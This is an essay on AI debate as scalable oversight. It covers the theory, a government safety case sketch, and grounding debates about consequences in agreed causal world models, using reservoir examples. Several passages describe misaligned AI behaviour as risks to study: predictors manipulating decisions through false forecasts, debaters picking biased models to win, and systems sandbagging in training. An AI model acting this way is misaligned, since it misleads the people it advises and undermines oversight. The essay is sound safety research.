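# Grounding AI debate about consequences in an agreed world model

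## What debate can guarantee, and why questions about consequences fall outside it

Debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions their supervisors could not answer alone. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge picks the winner. The judge is a human, or a model that predicts what a human would decide. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the method as a form of training. The two systems debate repeatedly, and the winner of each round is rewarded. If honest arguments tend to win, training should produce honest systems. Debate is one approach to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems whose work is too complex for people to check directly.

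In a round of debate, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge reads the exchange and names a winner. Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no further reply, the answer depends on how long an expedited passport takes, and the judge can settle that without comparing every possible destination. The possible arguments form a tree that is far too large for anyone to read. Strong debaters pick one path through it, and the result on that path is evidence about the whole tree. This works only if "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues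 leave for experiments to establish in each setting.

### The 2018 result

To see how far such a game could reach in principle, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm $H$ that reads a statement and returns true or false in polynomial time. Its running time, in other words, grows like a fixed power of the length of its input (the square, say, or the cube), whereas an exponential running time might double with every added symbol. If $H$ has to answer a question $q$ alone, it can handle the class of problems called P. With one helper who supplies evidence $x$, it can handle NP, the problems whose solutions are easy to check once somebody has found them. An opponent who may answer with $y$ takes it a step higher, and with more turns the question acquires the form

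$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots)$$

In words, Alice has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement such that, whatever Bob replies, and so on, until $H$ returns true. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the questions of this form make up PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The theorem is that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge with whom optimal play yields the right answer.

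Counting primes, another of their examples, shows how this works. Suppose Alice claims that there are 169 primes up to 1,000, when there are 168. She has to state how many lie in the lower half. If she gives the true figure, 95, she is committed to 74 in the upper half, which has only 73, so Bob challenges that half. She splits it in turn, Bob again picks the part with the surplus, and after about ten rounds they reach a single number, perhaps 749, that Alice must claim is prime. The judge only has to check that her counts add up in each round and then divide 749 by 7 to see that it isn't prime. The same method works for a long simulation, with the debaters halving the run until they disagree about one step.

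The judge has to do only a small share of the work. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) proved in *Debate is efficient with your time* that for anything a circuit of $s$ logical operations can compute, there is a debate in which the judge inspects at most $\log_2 s + 3$ bits. For a million operations, that is about 23 bits.

All of this assumes idealised players. The judge must always answer the final small question correctly, and the debaters must play optimally, with unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues called the result an analogy and did not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) criticises the original framework for assuming that the honest side can simulate a deterministic system for an exponential number of steps. Debaters with ordinary computing limits also encounter obfuscated arguments,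 which contain a flaw that neither side can feasibly locate. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) avoids these arguments for stable problems, where small errors in the parts cannot change the overall answer.

A winning strategy also doesn't help if training never finds it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) makes this point and adds a result about fallible judges. The paper constructs learning problems in which the best learner makes at most $d$ mistakes if every verdict is right, but at least on the order of $d \times k$ mistakes if $k$ verdicts are wrong. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the answers directly, $k$ corrupted answers add about $k$ mistakes, plus terms that matter less as $k$ grows. A few wrong verdicts can therefore cause many more mistakes in debate than the same number of corrupted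 answers would in ordinary online learning.

### What the safety case sketch claims

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tries to set out what debate would have to deliver in practice. The paper sketches a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. A developer might one day make this case for an AI agent that does AI research inside a company and could sabotage that research, for example with false results. The main claim is that debate training can put an upper bound on the share of misaligned outputs, as long as the system does not deliberately underperform in training. Continued training would maintain the bound during deployment, and the setting would have to be one where the remaining errors cannot add up to a disaster.

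Nobody can check the agent's harder answers against the truth, so Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary process, $M$, which writes out every possible argument and counterargument and asks a simulated human to judge every path. Running $M$ would take far too much computation, but debate should give roughly the same answers with much less. Whether those answers are true depends on what Buhl and colleagues call "good human input", which means that human judgements, real or simulated, reward correct answers reliably enough over the questions judges face. Random errors should average out in training, but systematic errors would not, and Buhl and colleagues expect this to be among the most challenging parts of the case.

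The theory models human judgement as an oracle, a source that answers a single query in one step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) treats the program under debate as a plan in ordinary language and each oracle call as a question for a human. The formal guarantee is therefore only as reliable as the oracle's answers.

Experiments give mixed support to the assumption about judges. Buhl and colleagues cite several in which debate made human and AI judges more accurate, with exceptions where debates had fewer rounds or the debaters had less of an information advantage over the judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) attributes most of the positive findings to set-ups that create an artificial information gap by withholding the reference material from the judge. The finding in the title of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate,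 but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) raises doubts about any scheme that replaces the human judge with a model, as the sketch does.

Buhl and colleagues do not think that anyone can currently make a strong alignment argument from their sketch. They have no robust way to show that a system has tried all the well-rewarded strategies in training, and their sketch includes no evidence of stability. They also restrict the domain to conceptual and empirical questions about AI research, without value judgements. UK AISI says more bluntly in its research agenda that no known technical mitigation is reliable past AGI (AI with human-level abilities in all areas).

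### A question with no last step

A hypothetical reservoir can hold 100 million cubic metres of water and holds 80 million today, just before a 120-day wet season. The operator could release 20 million now to make room for floodwater, but the town might then run short in the dry months. Will the release do good?

Even if two debaters skilfully narrow this question down to the rainfall in the third week, the judge cannot check the answer, because the rain has not fallen. In the prime-counting debate, the judge could carry out the final division. Irving and colleagues touched on the general problem when they remarked that nobody can usefully debate a coin flip if the coin is never revealed. They were discussing material too large to show in full, and their remedy was to let the debaters reveal small pieces that they cannot fake. Debaters cannot reveal any such piece of next month on the day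 the operator has to decide. The question also leaves "good" partly undefined, because it does not specify how much flooding would outweigh how much thirst.

The debaters could still ask the judge for an opinion about the third week's rain. Debate would then produce roughly what $M$ would, a thoroughly argued human opinion. That may be worth having, but the guarantee would cover only how well the debate matches that opinion, not whether the opinion is right about the rain.

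### The irreducibility objection

A reader sharpened this difficulty in a comment on the online version of the safety case sketch. The reader argued that most of the important questions for a safe AI system may take the form "forecast the impact of policy X on the world", followed by "is the impact good or bad?" X might be deploying the system's own successor, adopting a new governance structure or releasing a technology. In the reader's view, answering requires simulating the world, and the world is computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to learn its later state is to go through all the steps. The reader concluded that debate could hardly approximate a proof of a claim about such impacts, even if neither side was deceptive.

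Two troubles are mixed up in this. The computation is long, and nobody has the right program.

Debate is well suited to long computations. Irving and colleagues list simulating a physical process for an exponential number of steps as a problem in PSPACE, provided that the description of its state stays polynomial in size. Irreducibility does little harm here because, although it stops the debaters from skipping steps, the judge doesn't have to follow them all. But real debaters must still be able to run the computation, and the 2018 procedure works only if every step is deterministic. And when the world being simulated contains the AI system itself, as in the example of a successor, a fully detailed simulation would have to contain its own simulator, so some details must be left out.

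The missing program is a different sort of problem. The proof of the 2018 theorem starts from a problem that somebody has already defined and then chooses a judge to fit it. For the reservoir nobody has defined one. Suppose two engineers each write a program with the same daily bookkeeping,

$$S_{t+1} = S_t + I_t - R_t,$$

where $S_t$ is the water in store on day $t$, $I_t$ the inflow and $R_t$ the regular supply to the town. Anything above 100 million cubic metres spills and floods the valley. Both engineers put the regular supply at 15 million over the season, and both know that the town needs 75 million in store at the end of it. They differ only about the season's inflow, which is 45 million in program A and 25 million in program B.

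| Water in store on day 120 (million cubic metres) | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| No early release | 100, after a spill of 10 | 90 |
| Early release of 20 | 90 | 70, which is 5 short |

Every sum in the table is right, so a debate over the steps of either program would find no errors. But the release is wise if A describes the valley and a mistake if B does.

Lechner and colleagues suspect that disagreements of this sort are central to the problem. They think an AI system's advantage over people probably comes less from computation than from facts about the world that it has learned and they have not. Their example is AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. If it seems to solve a computationally hard problem, they argue, that is probably because it has learned something about the cases that occur in nature. A debater might then have the better inflow figure but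 no chain of checkable steps to support it. Buhl and colleagues have a similar worry. They say their argument could fail if some truths can be known only through heuristics that a system learns from many examples.

### Agreeing on the program first

One proposal is for both sides and the judge to agree on a single simulator or causal model before the debate starts, and then to debate only what it implies. "What will happen if the operator releases the water?" becomes "What does this program return when the early release is 20 million cubic metres?" Answering the second question is a computation with a transcript, a written record of every step, so debate theory can apply to it. How well the program represents the valley is a separate question that needs other evidence.

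The proposal depends on a world model, which is an explicit mathematical description of how actions change the world, including how uncertain those changes are. *AI and World Models* (2026) recounts that common descriptions stress physical laws of motion, while the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio advocates a model that weighs several hypotheses by the evidence, so that it can estimate the probability of harm without committing to one theory. The bookkeeping equation, with a probability attached to each inflow figure, would be a very small world model of Bengio's kind.

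A simulator is a program that runs a world model forward from a starting state, here 80 million cubic metres on day 0. *Heads or Tails* (2025) gives a stricter criterion, under which a simulator simulates its target to a given observer if the observer's model of the target is a causal abstraction of the simulator, roughly a coarser version with the same causes and effects. By that criterion, the operator and the town must share some picture of the valley's causes before they can agree that a program simulates it.

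A causal model is a world model that predicts what would follow from an intervention, not only what usually occurs together. Old records may show that the town ran short in years when the reservoir started low, but dry winters could have caused both. The operator needs to know what lowering the water on purpose would do. A specification states precisely which outcomes are acceptable, for instance "no spill, and at least 75 million cubic metres in store on day 120", and replaces the word "good". Guaranteed-safe AI, a family of proposals, also uses a world model and a specification, and adds a verifier to obtain a quantitative guarantee.

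Debate theory already includes a modest agreement of this type. Li and colleagues assume that all parties accept at the outset a simple procedure for combining the answers to sub-questions, such as a majority vote. Accepting a description of a river valley means agreeing to much more. In the *Topological Debate Framework*, a close relative of the proposal, the debaters choose how finely to simulate each part of an object, and then a program runs the simulation. In an online discussion of the framework, its author said that physical security questions were the main inspiration and conceded that not all questions fit. The author singled out underspecified questions as a difficulty that formally verified simulation software would not remove.

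## Writing the question so that a model can answer it

The engineers who wrote programs A and B disagreed only about the season's inflow. If they had also made different choices about the starting level, the operator's options, the time horizon or the town's needs, they would have had no common question to debate.

These choices are easier to see in a smaller reservoir example that can be worked out by hand. The reservoir's level is 6 today, and the dam overflows when the level reaches 10. The operator plans to keep the gates shut for three days. Each day has a 0.2 probability of being wet. The level rises by 2 on a wet day and does not change on a dry one. The operator will accept the plan if the risk of an overflow is below 15%.

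| What the parties must fix | In the reservoir example |
|---|---|
| Starting state | Level 6 |
| Available actions | Keep the gates shut, or release 2 units of water today |
| Rules of change | Up 2 on a wet day (probability 0.2), no change on a dry day, each day independent of the others |
| Time horizon | Three days |
| Outcome variable | Whether the level reaches 10 |
| Threshold | Acceptable if the probability is below 15% |

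Two wet days take the level from 6 to 10, so an overflow needs at least two wet days out of three. There are three ways to get exactly two, and one way to get three:

$$3 \times 0.2^2 \times 0.8 + 0.2^3 = 0.096 + 0.008 = 0.104$$

The risk is 10.4%, and the plan is acceptable. A debater who claims the risk is 16% has to say which term is wrong, and the judge can redo the multiplication.

The verdict depends heavily on how the parties fill in the table. Over four days the risk is 18.1%, and the same plan fails. If today's level is really 8, a single wet day is enough, and the risk is 48.8%. The assumption that wet days are independent also matters, because a rival model in which they come in runs can give a higher risk. A debater who wants the plan rejected can therefore succeed without falsifying any arithmetic if it gets the question written for four days. This is a good reason to settle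 the wording before anyone assigns the debaters their sides.

Even a perfect theory of physics would not specify the starting state. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give the example of whether a molecule is toxic to humans, which depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws alone. They also give a formula for how the guarantee weakens over a longer horizon. If a model goes wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a plan that provably meets its specification in the model for $n$ steps will meet it in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. If each step is a day and $\epsilon$ is 1%, this lower bound is 97% for three days and 30% for a season of 120 days.

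### Seeing and doing

To compare plans, the program also needs a rule for what an early release does, and past experience is the obvious source. Suppose a neighbouring dam has a log of 1,000 days, with storms on 20% of them. The operators released water early on 90% of storm days and 10% of calm days. A storm caused a flood with probability 0.2 after an early release and 0.5 without one, and there were no floods on calm days.

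| | Days | Floods |
|---|---|---|
| Storm, early release | 180 | 36 |
| Storm, no release | 20 | 10 |
| No storm, early release | 80 | 0 |
| No storm, no release | 720 | 0 |

Releasing water makes floods less likely. If the operators released water every day, floods would come on 4% of days (0.2 × 0.2), and if they never did, on 10% (0.2 × 0.5). But the operators mostly release water when a storm is on its way, so floods followed 36 of the 260 releases, or 13.8%, and 10 of the 740 days without a release, or 1.4%. A debater could quote these last two percentages truthfully and wrongly argue that releasing water makes a flood ten times as likely.

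The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a notation for this difference. $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability of $y$ among the cases where somebody sees $x$, and $P(y \mid do(x))$ is the probability of $y$ if somebody makes $x$ happen. *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* (Pearl, 2013) uses the example of a barometer. A low reading is evidence of a coming storm, but only if nobody has set the needle by hand. *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects* (2013) uses a garden sprinkler. Someone who sees it running can infer that the season is dry, unless they turned it on themselves.

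To work out the effect of an action, Pearl starts from a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. Each variable has a mechanism that sets its value from its causes. An action overrules one mechanism and leaves the others alone. For the dam, this means deleting the arrow from "storm" to "release", because the operator now decides without regard to the weather, and keeping the arrows from both of them to "flood". If $z$ stands for the weather, the graph yields

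$$P(\text{flood} \mid do(\text{release})) = \sum_z P(\text{flood} \mid \text{release}, z)\,P(z) = 0.2 \times 0.2 + 0 \times 0.8 = 0.04$$

The misleading 13.8% comes from weighting the same flood rates differently. Stormy days make up 69% of the days on which the operators released water, but only 20% of all days.

A longer log would not have helped the debaters choose between these sums. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, argues that no amount of passive observation is enough to establish the effect of an intervention. The formula above also assumes that storms are the only common cause of releases and floods, and Pearl points out that this assumption cannot be tested with data on those three variables. *Reconciling Causality and Statistics* (2020) makes the general point that different causal models can generate exactly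 the same observed distribution. If the log had no column for storms, a model in which opening the gates itself floods the valley would fit it perfectly, with 13.8% and 1.4% as the true effects. The parties therefore have to agree on the causal arrows as well as the data.

The third level of Pearl's hierarchy, above seeing and doing, is imagining, which covers questions about what would have happened otherwise. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) still uses all three levels. Suppose a storm floods the valley on a day when the gates stayed shut, and an inquiry asks whether a release would have prevented the flood. The figures 0.2 and 0.5 don't settle this, even if they come from a perfect experiment. If every storm that floods the valley after a release would also have flooded it without one, a release would have prevented 60% of the floods that happened with the gates shut. If no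 storm would flood the valley in both cases, a release would have prevented all of them. A model that is good enough for planning may be too weak for assigning blame, so the parties need to know which they need it for before they choose a model.

People confuse seeing with doing even when real decisions are at stake. Futarchy is the economist Robin Hanson's proposal to make decisions with conditional prediction markets, in which people bet on an outcome and get their money back unless a stated condition comes true. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, Dynomight objects that such markets estimate $P(A \mid B)$ when the decision-maker needs $P(A \mid do(B))$. Suppose Tesla's board wants to know whether firing Elon Musk would raise the share price. Traders may think that a new chief executive would do slightly better, but also that the chair would fire Musk only if she hated him and wanted to wreck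 the company. The price conditional on his firing would then be low, although the firing itself would help. Dynomight argues that promising to follow the market doesn't solve this, because traders then bid on what the market's choice would reveal.

Hanson's reply, *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, notes that prices conditional on random decisions avoid the problem. Likewise, if the dam's operators had tossed a coin each day to decide whether to release water, the log would show floods after about 4% of releases and 10% of non-releases, and we could estimate the effect of a release without a causal graph. But few towns would accept random decisions about releases when a storm is coming.

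### The value judgement in the outcome variable

The operator could also release 2 units today, which would bring the level down to 4. An overflow would then require three wet days in a row, so the risk would drop from 10.4% to 0.8%. But suppose the town needs a level of at least 6 at the end of the third day. It is certain to have that if the gates stay shut. After a release, it will fall short if all three days are dry, which has a probability of 51.2%.

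The program can return all four probabilities, and debaters can check them, but they do not determine which plan is better. Releasing water removes 9.6 points of flood risk and adds 51.2 points of shortage risk. If floods and shortages are the only harms that count, releasing water is better only if a flood is more than 5.3 times as bad as a shortage (51.2 divided by 9.6). The judge can verify that ratio, but whether a flood is that much worse depends on who lives in the valley and what people think they owe each other. A more detailed simulation of the water would not help answer that question.

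The original specification already contained an implicit judgement about this. With "does the level reach 10?" as the outcome variable, it gave no weight to a shortage and treated an overflow onto empty fields the same as one that drowns somebody. The 15% is also a judgement. Dalrymple and colleagues want the specification to encode society's criteria for risk, ideally chosen by collective deliberation. Even with formal definitions of harm, somebody would still have to choose among them. One modest alternative is to leave the weights out of the program. The debate would settle the four probabilities, and the town would then choose between the plans. This would keep the value judgement visible, but the debate would no longer produce a yes or no.

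### Answers that change the outcome

Suppose the operator publishes the 10.4%. Farmers along the shore fill their tanks whenever they hear of a risk of 5% or more, which lowers the level by 1. From a level of 5, an overflow takes three wet days, so the risk is now 0.8% and the published figure is wrong. If the operator publishes 0.8% instead, the farmers leave their tanks empty and the risk is 10.4%. No figure the operator could publish would be accurate.

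Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In their main example, the prediction is self-fulfilling. A bank decides that a borrower is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives an example closer to that of the farmers, in which an epidemic forecast prompts drastic public health measures and then looks wrong in hindsight. According to *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), such effects occur whenever a prediction concerns people. That may be too sweeping, since a forecast has no effect if nobody hears about it, but a forecast that someone requested to help make a decision is a clear case.

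Perdomo and colleagues give each predictive model $\theta$ its own distribution, $D(\theta)$, of outcomes once people act on that model's predictions. They add that a reader who knows causal inference can think of $D(\theta)$ as the result of a do-intervention that sets the model to $\theta$. This suggests repairing the reservoir question by making the announcement part of the action. The risk is 10.4% if the operator keeps the gates shut and publishes nothing, and 0.8% if the operator keeps the gates shut and publishes 10.4%. Each combination has a definite answer that the debaters can check. Both risks are under 15%, so the plan is acceptable whatever the operator publishes, even though no published figure would be accurate.

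If the operator doesn't know how the farmers will react, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model allow a set of possible behaviours, without assigning them probabilities, and that the plan be required to meet the specification under every one. The plan does so here, because the risk is acceptable whether or not the farmers fill their tanks. The verdict of a debate is also an announcement that people may react to. Residents who hear that the dam is safe, and that two AI systems have debated the question, may not put out their sandbags. If the outcome variable is flood damage, the program has to include that reaction.

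Social scientists long debated whether accurate public forecasts are possible. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, traces this debate to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing them can make them wrong. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, used fixed-point theorems to prove that predictions can influence outcomes and still match them. Perdomo shows that an algorithm can find such predictions efficiently, even if people react as abruptly as the farmers do, provided the forecaster may randomise.

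What this achieves depends on how strictly one defines a match. The 1954 results required only that predictions and outcomes agree on average. The operator can meet that standard by tossing a fair coin and publishing either 10.4% or 0.8%. The published risk and the true risk then both average 5.6%, although every announcement is wrong. Perdomo's standard is much stricter and requires agreement across many subgroups and levels of prediction. But he proves that a forecast can pass every test of this kind and still explain none of the variation in outcomes.

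Performative predictions also give forecasters an incentive to be dishonest. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, the chance that a coin lands heads depends partly on the forecast. With one choice of their parameters, a forecast of 75% heads makes the true chance exactly 75%. But a forecaster scored on squared error does better by announcing 83%. This raises the true chance to only 77%, but the score improves because the coin is now more predictable. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, worries that a powerful AI system with the same incentive could push the world towards whatever is easiest to predict.

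Asking for a separate prediction for each action, as in the repaired reservoir question, removes this effect, because the response to the prediction is now part of the condition. But Hudson points out that it introduces another. Suppose a decision-maker wants a good outcome, which has a 50% chance under one action and 25% under another. A predictor with a logarithmic score has an expected score of −0.69 if it is honest and the decision-maker picks the better action. If it claims the better action has only a 20% chance, the decision-maker picks the worse one, so the false prediction is never tested. The worse action's result is also easier to predict, which raises the predictor's expected score to −0.56.

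Hudson's solution is to use two or more predictors and score each one on how much more accurate it is than the others. If an action makes the outcome easier to predict, all the predictors benefit equally, so none gains by steering the decision-maker toward it. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision-maker picks the best action. In a toy environment, models trained this way became more accurate and less manipulative. The main theorem assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities, which is a strong assumption for hard questions.

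In a debate about a fixed program, the debaters' reward depends on what the program returns, so they gain nothing in that round by making the valley more predictable. The person or system that supplies the model can still have an incentive to do so if it is rewarded for forecasts that people act on.

### Questions that resist

Complexity alone doesn't disqualify a question. Nobody can predict which of the three days will be wet, so the reservoir program uses a probability of 0.2. Dalrymple and colleagues respond similarly to the objection that the world is too chaotic to model. They argue that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that any other approach to safety would also depend, less openly, on assumptions about the world.

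Cases are harder when an entry in the table stays blank. Pearl's method requires the modeller to say which mechanism an action overrules. That is easy for a sluice gate, but nobody could list the mechanisms that would change under "adopt a new governance structure", an example from the comment on the safety case sketch. Records may not help either. Pearl remarks that a shop cannot tell from its sales data what will happen if it doubles a price, because customers may react differently from last time, and a new technology has no precedent at all. Sometimes the parties can draw the graph, but the available data still do not determine the effect. Pearl's procedure then returns a failure instead of an estimate. This is better than a made-up number, but it gives the debaters nothing to argue about.

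Questions that depend mainly on what people will do are also difficult. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both highly accurate and interpretable, and note that such a model would amount to an AGI. Their alternative, a set of possible behaviours, works well for farmers who either fill their tanks or don't. For a whole economy, the set might have to be so broad that every plan fails under some behaviour in it. In the discussion of the *Topological Debate Framework*, a commenter named biology and human judgement as hard areas and gave "Does this gene therapy work?" as an example. The commenter thought one could at least imagine a simulator for that question, but that it would give the dishonest side many openings. The framework's author agreed that users would have to come up with a program that captures their question, and called this "kicking the can down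 the road".

Finally, some disputes are entirely about which outcome variable to use. Two neighbours may accept every forecast about a proposed dam, including how much power it will generate and which village it will submerge, and still disagree about whether to build it. If the specification favours one side, whoever wrote it has decided the question before the debate begins.

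## Choosing between rival models, and whether this only moves the dispute

In the three-day reservoir example, the program calculated a 10.4% risk of overflow by treating each day's weather as independent of the day before. Suppose a second engineer objects that rain in this valley comes in spells. In her model, the probability of rain is 0.6 after a wet day and 0.1 after a dry day. Over a long period, 20% of days are still wet, since 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.2, so counting wet days alone would not distinguish the two models.

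Everything else stays the same, so an overflow still needs at least two wet days out of three.

| Weather on the three days | Independent days | Rain in spells |
|---|---|---|
| Wet, wet, wet | 0.8% | 7.2% |
| Wet, wet, dry | 3.2% | 4.8% |
| Wet, dry, wet | 3.2% | 0.8% |
| Dry, wet, wet | 3.2% | 4.8% |
| Risk of an overflow | 10.4% | 17.6% |

The operator accepts risks below 15%. Keeping the gates shut is therefore acceptable in the first model and unacceptable in the second.

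This suggests an objection to the proposal, that whoever picks the model picks the answer. As with programs A and B, a debate can check the sums in either column but not which column describes the valley. The parties have to settle that before the debate starts, and the theorems about debate don't apply to that stage. They could hold another debate about which model is better, but the judge would then need a standard for good models. The parties might disagree about the standard too, and a debate about standards would need a further standard, and so on.

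Capable AI systems could make this worse. The second engineer changed one assumption and said so, but a simulator of a real valley may contain hundreds of assumptions, and many settings of them will match the known rainfall. A debater with more skill than the judge could search those settings for a model that looks neutral but supports its side. It could then win without lying about what the model implies.

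No reply fully answers this objection. But moving a dispute is worthwhile if the new one is easier to settle, and how much easier it is varies enormously by question.

### Reducing the dispute to one number

The two engineers agree about the level, the dam, the effect of a wet day and the share of days that are wet. Let $q$ be the probability that a wet day follows a wet day. If 20% of all days are wet, the probability that a wet day follows a dry one has to be $(1-q)/4$. The risk of an overflow is then

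$$0.2q + 0.2(1-q)\,\frac{1-q}{4} + 0.8\,\frac{1-q}{4}\,q \;=\; 0.05 + 0.3q - 0.15q^2.$$

The first term on the left is the probability that the first two days are both wet, whatever happens on the third. The next is the probability of wet, dry, wet, and the last is the probability of dry, wet, wet. The risk is 10.4% when $q = 0.2$, which makes the days independent, and 17.6% when $q = 0.6$. It equals 15% when $q = 1 - 1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.42.

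The engineers can now ask whether $q$ is above or below 0.42. This is a question about past weather, so anyone with the rain records can start answering it by counting how often a wet day was followed by another wet day. The engineers don't need to agree on the exact value. If one thinks $q$ is 0.5 and the other thinks it is 0.7, they put the risk at 16.3% and 18.7%, and both reject the plan, so a debater gains nothing by arguing that 0.6 is slightly too high.

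Comparing the models also shows which facts are worth finding out. Both columns of the table give the first day a 20% chance of rain because the example leaves yesterday's weather unknown. Yesterday's weather makes no difference in the independent model, but in the spells model the plan's risk is 40.8% if yesterday was wet and 11.8% if it was dry. If the operator learned that yesterday was dry, the plan would pass in both models, and the operator would no longer need to choose between them.

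### What the records can settle

We can see how quickly the records could end the dispute by comparing the probabilities the two models assign to each day's weather, given the previous day's.

| Pair of days | Probability in the spells model | Probability in the independent model | Ratio | Share of pairs if the spells model is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet, then wet | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 12% |
| Wet, then dry | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 8% |
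| Dry, then wet | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 8% |
| Dry, then dry | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | 72% |

Multiplying the ratios for all the pairs in a record gives the likelihood ratio, the factor by which the record favours the spells model. It is easier to add up the logarithms. If the spells model is true, each day adds on average

$$0.12 \ln 3 + 0.16 \ln 0.5 + 0.72 \ln 1.125 \approx 0.1057.$$

A ratio of 100 to 1 corresponds to $\ln 100 \approx 4.605$, and 4.605 divided by 0.1057 is about 44. We should therefore expect the records to favour the spells model 100 to 1 after roughly 44 days. If the independent model is true, a similar calculation gives 45 days for the same odds in its favour.

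These are averages, and a particular stretch of 44 days can be much more or much less informative. The standard deviation of the total is about 3.6, so ratios as far apart as 3 to 1 and 4,000 to 1 would be unremarkable. Three wet seasons of 120 days each would make a misleading result unlikely, because the expected total would then be more than three standard deviations above zero.

When data are this easy to collect, the parties' initial opinions hardly matter. Someone who starts out thinking the odds are 1,000 to 1 against rain coming in spells should reach even odds after about 65 days of records, and 100 to 1 in favour after about 109. The objection was that whoever picks the model picks the answer. Here both sides can use the rainfall records to choose the model, provided they agree in advance to accept the result. Whether people with opposed interests will accept such a test is a question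 about negotiation.

Telling models apart takes longer when they nearly agree. Suppose one engineer says $q$ is 0.40 and the other says 0.45. Their verdicts differ because 0.42 lies between the two figures. If the higher figure is true, it takes about 3,000 days of records, or more than eight years, to favour it 100 to 1. But the two risks are 14.6% and 15.5%, so choosing the wrong model would do little damage.

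Rare disasters are a much worse case. Suppose the town also needs to know how often a flood large enough to destroy the dam occurs, and one model puts it at once in 100 years and another at once in 1,000. A year with such a flood favours the higher rate 10 to 1. A year without one favours the lower rate by a factor of only 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. If the higher rate is true, the average gain per year is

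$$0.01 \ln 10 + 0.99 \ln \frac{0.99}{0.999} \approx 0.0141,$$

and 100 to 1 takes about 330 years. If the lower rate is true, it takes about 680. A full century without a flood favours the lower rate by about 2.5 to 1, which would persuade nobody who had a reason to resist. A person who began at 1,000 to 1 against the true, higher rate would need some 490 years of records to reach even odds. And this time the choice matters a great deal, because one model makes the disaster ten times as likely as the other.

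Few rivers have records that long, and a river that did would have changed over the centuries. Hydrologists might pool ten years of records from each of 33 valleys to get 330 years of data. But pooling is valid only if the valleys all have the same flood rate and do not flood in the same storms. Those assumptions form another model, which the parties can also dispute. So the regress stops after one step for everyday rain but continues for the flood that would destroy the dam.

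### Learning the prior

Even with plentiful data, we can't choose a model by fit alone. A "model" that simply lists the rainy dates from 44 days of records gives those records a probability of 1. The spells model, if true, typically gives a 44-day record a probability of about 1 in 35 million. The list fits the records far better, but it is useless for forecasting the next three days.

We reject the list because nobody had any reason to believe it before seeing the records. Its prior, the probability a person gives a hypothesis before looking at the data, is tiny. There are about 18 trillion possible lists for 44 days, and someone who spreads her belief evenly over them gives each one a prior far too low for a perfect fit to make up for.

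A neural network also favours some hypotheses over others before it sees any data, but not necessarily the ones a person would favour. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2018 debate paper, thinks this is a safety problem. In *Learning the prior* (paulfchristiano, 2020), he suggested training AI systems to use human priors instead. Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, developed the idea and called it imitative generalisation.

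Barnes's *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* gives the example of a system that learns to recognise dog breeds. In all its training photos, the huskies are standing on snow. Two rules then fit the photos equally well: "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf", and "if the bottom half of the picture is white, it is a husky". A network may learn the rule about white pixels and fail to recognise a husky on grass. People would find the white-pixel rule absurd, even if they had never heard of huskies.

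Christiano's method looks for a hypothesis $z$, written so that people can read it, that does well on both counts. If $D$ is the set of past cases, each with a question $x$ and a known answer $y$, the method chooses the $z$ that maximises

$$\log \text{Prior}(z) + \sum_{(x,y)\in D} \log P(y \mid x, z).$$

The first term measures how plausible people find $z$ before they see the data. The second measures how well people would have predicted the known answers if they had assumed $z$. Both are human judgements, but there are far too many cases for people to judge, so models learn to imitate the judgements. Barnes adds that people could compare two hypotheses at a time and say which is more plausible, rather than produce probabilities from nothing, and the models would learn from these comparisons.

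Once the search has found the best hypothesis, people use it to answer a random sample of the new questions, and a network learns from those answers to predict how people would answer the rest. The network doesn't have to generalize from the old questions to the new ones, because people have already done that with the help of $z$. In the example, people read that a husky looks like a wolf and correctly label the husky on the grass.

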